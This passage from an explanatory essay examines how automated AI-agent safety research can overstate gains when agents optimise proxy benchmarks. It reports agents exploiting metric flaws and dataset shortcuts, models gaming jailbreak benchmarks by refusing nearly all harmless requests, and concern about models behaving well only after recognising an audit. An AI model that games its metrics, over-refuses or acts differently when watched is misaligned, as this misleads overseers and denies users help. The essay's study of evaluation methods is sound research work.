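Let f be the FDR for the proxy, and let g be the share of accepted, true proxy improvements that don't help the target. An accepted candidate can fail to help the target in two ways. It may be null on the proxy, with probability f, or it may truly improve the proxy and still not help, with probability (1 − f)g. The FDR for the target is therefore

f + (1 − f)g.

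This assumes that candidates with no effect on the proxy don't help the target either. In the running example, BH at 10% has an f of 9.5%. If g is 40%, the FDR for the target is

0.095 + 0.905 × 0.40 ≈ 0.46.

Of the roughly 60 candidates that the team accepts, about 32 improve the target, 22 improve only the proxy, and five or six have no effect.

A larger test set doesn't lower this rate. With 10,000 items per candidate, BH would find nearly all of the 100 proxy improvements, along with about ten null candidates. Forty of the 100 wouldn't help the target, so about 50 of the 110 accepted candidates would be useless, which is still about 46%. Bonferroni, a stricter correction, makes f almost zero but only lowers the rate to 40%. Halving f would lower the rate from 46% to 43%, while halving g would lower it to 28%.

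The 40% is an assumption, and nobody has measured g for a real safety sweep. A team that has never compared its proxy with its target can't tell from the sweep's scores whether g is 4% or 80%.

### When the useless candidates gain the most

In the calculation above, useful and useless candidates raise the proxy by the same amount. Suppose instead that the 60 useful candidates raise it by 4 points and the 40 useless ones by 6, because exploiting a flaw is easier than making a model safer. With 1,000 items, BH at 10% would accept about 34 useful candidates, 38 that improve only the proxy, and 7 or 8 null ones. Among accepted candidates, g rises from 40% to about 53%, and the FDR for the target rises to 57%.

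The effect on the top scorer is much larger. It would be useless in about 40% of sweeps if the gains were equal, but in about 97% with these gains. A larger test set would make this worse, because a useful candidate would no longer occasionally rank first by luck.

This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identified in 2018. In the regressional form, selecting for high scores also selects for whatever else raises the score. In the extremal form, the measure and the goal stop moving together at extreme values. In the causal form, the two were correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. In the adversarial form, an agent exploits the measure on purpose. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated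 Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the gap between measure and goal widens as optimisation gets stronger, whether or not the optimiser intends to cheat.

### Climbing one benchmark

In the August study, Chen and colleagues tested how far gains on one benchmark carry over to others. They set up three teams of eight agents to make a small model, Phi-4-mini, resist jailbreaks. Each team saw scores from only one benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them.

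All three teams made progress on their own benchmark. The best method from a typical agent closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three jailbreak benchmarks that the team had never seen. For every team, the average score changed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with scores rising on one benchmark and falling on the other two.

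Gains of 69% and 79% are far too large to be luck, so a significance test would have correctly accepted these methods as improvements on their own benchmarks. Describing the result as resistance to jailbreaks would have been an error. Three winners are too few to estimate g, and g is probably higher among winners than among the other accepted methods.

In the same experiment, useless methods gained more. A model can easily score well on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. An over-refusal gate rejected any model that refused too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for the accepted ones, and 95% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43%. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the gate required 58%.

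Optimizing for several benchmarks at once worked much better, producing gains on all ten hidden benchmarks in the main part of the study. The main jailbreak run used HarmBench and JailbreakBench as visible benchmarks and StrongREJECT as the hidden one.

Some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. The hidden power-seeking test used different games from one of the visible benchmarks, and the hidden privacy test used questions about a different regulation from one of the visible benchmarks. Results on these hidden tests show that the methods work in new scenarios, but a flaw in the benchmark's design could affect both the visible and hidden tests.

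*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a narrower title, limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. Anthropic's summary of the study adds that some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark for them exists.

### Audits across the leaderboard

Chen and colleagues also used their audits of methods from different parts of the leaderboard to test whether a higher benchmark score leads to better behaviour. The table gives the scores for the two failures they checked, with lower scores being safer.

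| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the middle method did about as well as the winner, given that each score has a margin of error of about 0.6. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner.

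Chen and colleagues offer three explanations and say that their experiments can't distinguish between them. Above some score, gains on the visible benchmarks may no longer correspond to anything the audit measures. Small models trained for 30 minutes may have reached the limit of how safe they can become. Or the audit score may improve steadily with the logarithm of the benchmark score, in which case the returns only appear to flatten.

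Only the first explanation involves a flaw in the metric. A team could test it by adding different benchmarks to the visible set, and test the second by training larger models for longer. Auditing more methods in the top half would help test the third. Whichever explanation is right, a team working on these two failures would have lost little by choosing a method from the middle of the leaderboard with fewer side effects than the winner.

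### Transfer to new data and to production

One of the ideas from Wen and colleagues' agents was to estimate how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and train on the corrected labels. This method recovered 78% of the performance gap on small models, but in production it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The production result is weaker evidence against the metric than it first appears.

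Wen and colleagues traced the disappointing result to the base model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to extract those preferences properly, because they tried only one simple way of asking. The method's score on small models may have been accurate for those models. But if the target is a method that works on production models, this method counts towards g until someone gets it to work on them.

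The shortcuts that agents found, such as choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, are more worrying because they also worked on a second test set, a check that many teams would trust. The second set contained problems that were harder or came from another competition. On the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and learned which groups were usually correct. These shortcuts probably carried over because the researchers built both test sets in the same way, so both contained the same patterns.

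Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several domains and datasets, then testing their ideas on entirely new ones. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran a similar test on tasks in which agents use a computer terminal. The prompt optimiser GEPA made strong gains on a first set of tasks, but these carried over weakly or negatively when the researchers introduced a second set.

### A second metric built differently

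The easiest remedy is to test accepted candidates on another metric that the agents never saw. This helps less when more of the useless candidates also exploit the second metric. Suppose the team retests the 60 accepted candidates from the running example on 1,000 items from a second benchmark, at the 0.05 significance level, and every useful candidate gains 4 points there too.

| Share of proxy-only candidates that also gain 4 points on the second metric | Useful candidates that pass | Useless candidates that pass | False share for the target |
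| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28 or 29 | 1 or 2 | 5% |
| A quarter | 28 or 29 | 6 | 17% |
| Half | 28 or 29 | 10 | 27% |
| All | 28 or 29 | 19 | 40% |

Adding a second metric with completely different flaws would cut the share of discoveries that are false from 46% to 5%, while adding one with the same flaws would barely reduce it. For example, a model that refuses every request would pass any number of jailbreak benchmarks, so a metric added to a jailbreak benchmark should include harmless requests.

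In the August study, a benchmark qualified for inclusion if it differed from the others for the same failure in at least one of four respects: its subject area, the way its designers generated the data, its scoring method, or its type of interaction. That is a sensible minimum for the visible benchmarks, but a confirmation metric should differ in all four if possible. In particular, a second benchmark with the same AI judge can repeat that judge's systematic errors. (Random judge errors are a separate problem, discussed with correlated tests.)

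The second metric may also rule out useful candidates. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Gringras that found almost no agreement between safety benchmarks, with most of the variation coming from interactions between particular models and particular benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure different things, a useful candidate may improve only one of them. Agreement can also mislead. The paper cites evidence that many safety scores rise with general capability, so two benchmarks might both improve just because a model became more capable.

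Passing a second metric shows that the gain isn't specific to the first one. It supports a claim about the safety property itself only to the extent that the two metrics have different flaws. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that combining correlated evidence is an unsolved problem for automated alignment research, so a team shouldn't treat five passes on related benchmarks as five independent confirmations.

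### Measuring the target on a random subset

A more direct remedy is to measure the target itself, or something much closer to it, on a few candidates, for example through a week of testing by human experts or a trial in realistic use. This is too expensive for 2,000 candidates but may be affordable for 20 of the 60 accepted ones. The team has to choose the 20 at random, because the top scorers are the most likely to have exploited the proxy and would not represent all 60.

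Suppose nine of the 20 sampled candidates don't help the target. The best estimate is that 45% of the list is false, but the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. If all 20 helped, up to six of the 60 on the list could still be useless, at 95% confidence. A random check can therefore put an upper limit on the false share of the list, but it gives little information about any one candidate outside the sample.

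In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), Netflix researchers compared predictions from 14 days of data with results measured after 63 days, for 200 A/B tests. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the tests with a significant positive effect at 63 days. When most tests show no significant effect, a proxy can agree with the target nearly all the time and still miss many of the effects that are significant.

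*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix chose a new proxy by estimating how much the company's main long-term metric would have improved if each option had guided launches in 123 past tests. A safety team could keep a similar record of target measurements. But industry experts quoted in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) expect simple proxies to work poorly when the outcome is rare or a change is radical, and safety research often involves both rare failures and unusual new methods.

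Random checks can also correct a biased judge for a single candidate. Suppose an AI judge grades a candidate and the baseline on all 2,500 confirmation items, and human experts regrade a random 500. The judge finds a gain of 4 points overall and 5 points on those 500, while the humans find 2 points on the 500. The simplest corrected estimate is

2 + (4 − 5) = 1 point.

The human grades keep the judge's errors from biasing the estimate, and the judge's grades on the other items adjust for chance differences between those items and the 500 that humans graded. This is a version of prediction-powered inference, which in general multiplies the adjustment by a weight that depends on how well the judge predicts the human grades. With a suitable weight and a large enough sample, a poor judge improves the estimate little but doesn't make it worse.

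Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, used simulations and data from online experiments to compare this approach with estimates that rely entirely on the proxy. On data from 64,000 retail customers, the proxy-only estimate was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A test for disagreement between the two estimates detected the problem in only 11% of random splits. The paper therefore recommends treating a detected disagreement as a warning, but not treating a passed test as proof that the proxy is sound. In a dataset of 14 million users, the test detected a similar problem, but the bias remained.

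The corrected estimate needs enough observed outcomes. When purchases were rare, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time with 30,000 users. A safety team would face the same difficulty if its 500 regraded items contained only a few failures. Human regrading also corrects only the scores, so it cannot fix a benchmark that tests the wrong situations.

### Checks for known side effects

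A team can often predict how agents might exploit a metric and test for it directly. Chen and colleagues did this when they let agents optimise for the Petri audit, across ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. They expected that a model producing nonsense would look harmless, that a model might behave well only after recognising an audit, and that agents might reduce one kind of harm by increasing another. They added a gate against each, and another against over-refusal.

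Without the over-refusal gate, two searches would each have selected a model that refused too much. In the first, a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the gates rejected 73 of 340 submissions, 69 of them for over-refusal. The highest-scoring submission had a combined score of 48, compared with 22 for the best one that passed. It was safer on nine of the ten behaviours but refused more harmless requests. In the second search, on a 72-billion-parameter model, all 12 rejected submissions that outscored the winner had failed the same gate.

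Gates become part of what the search optimises, so the best submission that passes will often be close to the limit, as both winners were. On a scale from 1 to 10, the smaller model's over-refusal score rose from 1.011 to 1.047, and the lower end of its confidence interval was exactly at the gate's limit. The increase was small, but this gate had the same weakness as the capability gate described earlier, and a non-inferiority test would be better here too.

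A non-inferiority test can show that one known side effect is smaller than a stated margin on the kinds of request it includes, but it can't rule out side effects the team didn't think to measure. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into removing exploitable patterns from their datasets before the April study, but none of them predicted the shortcuts their agents found.
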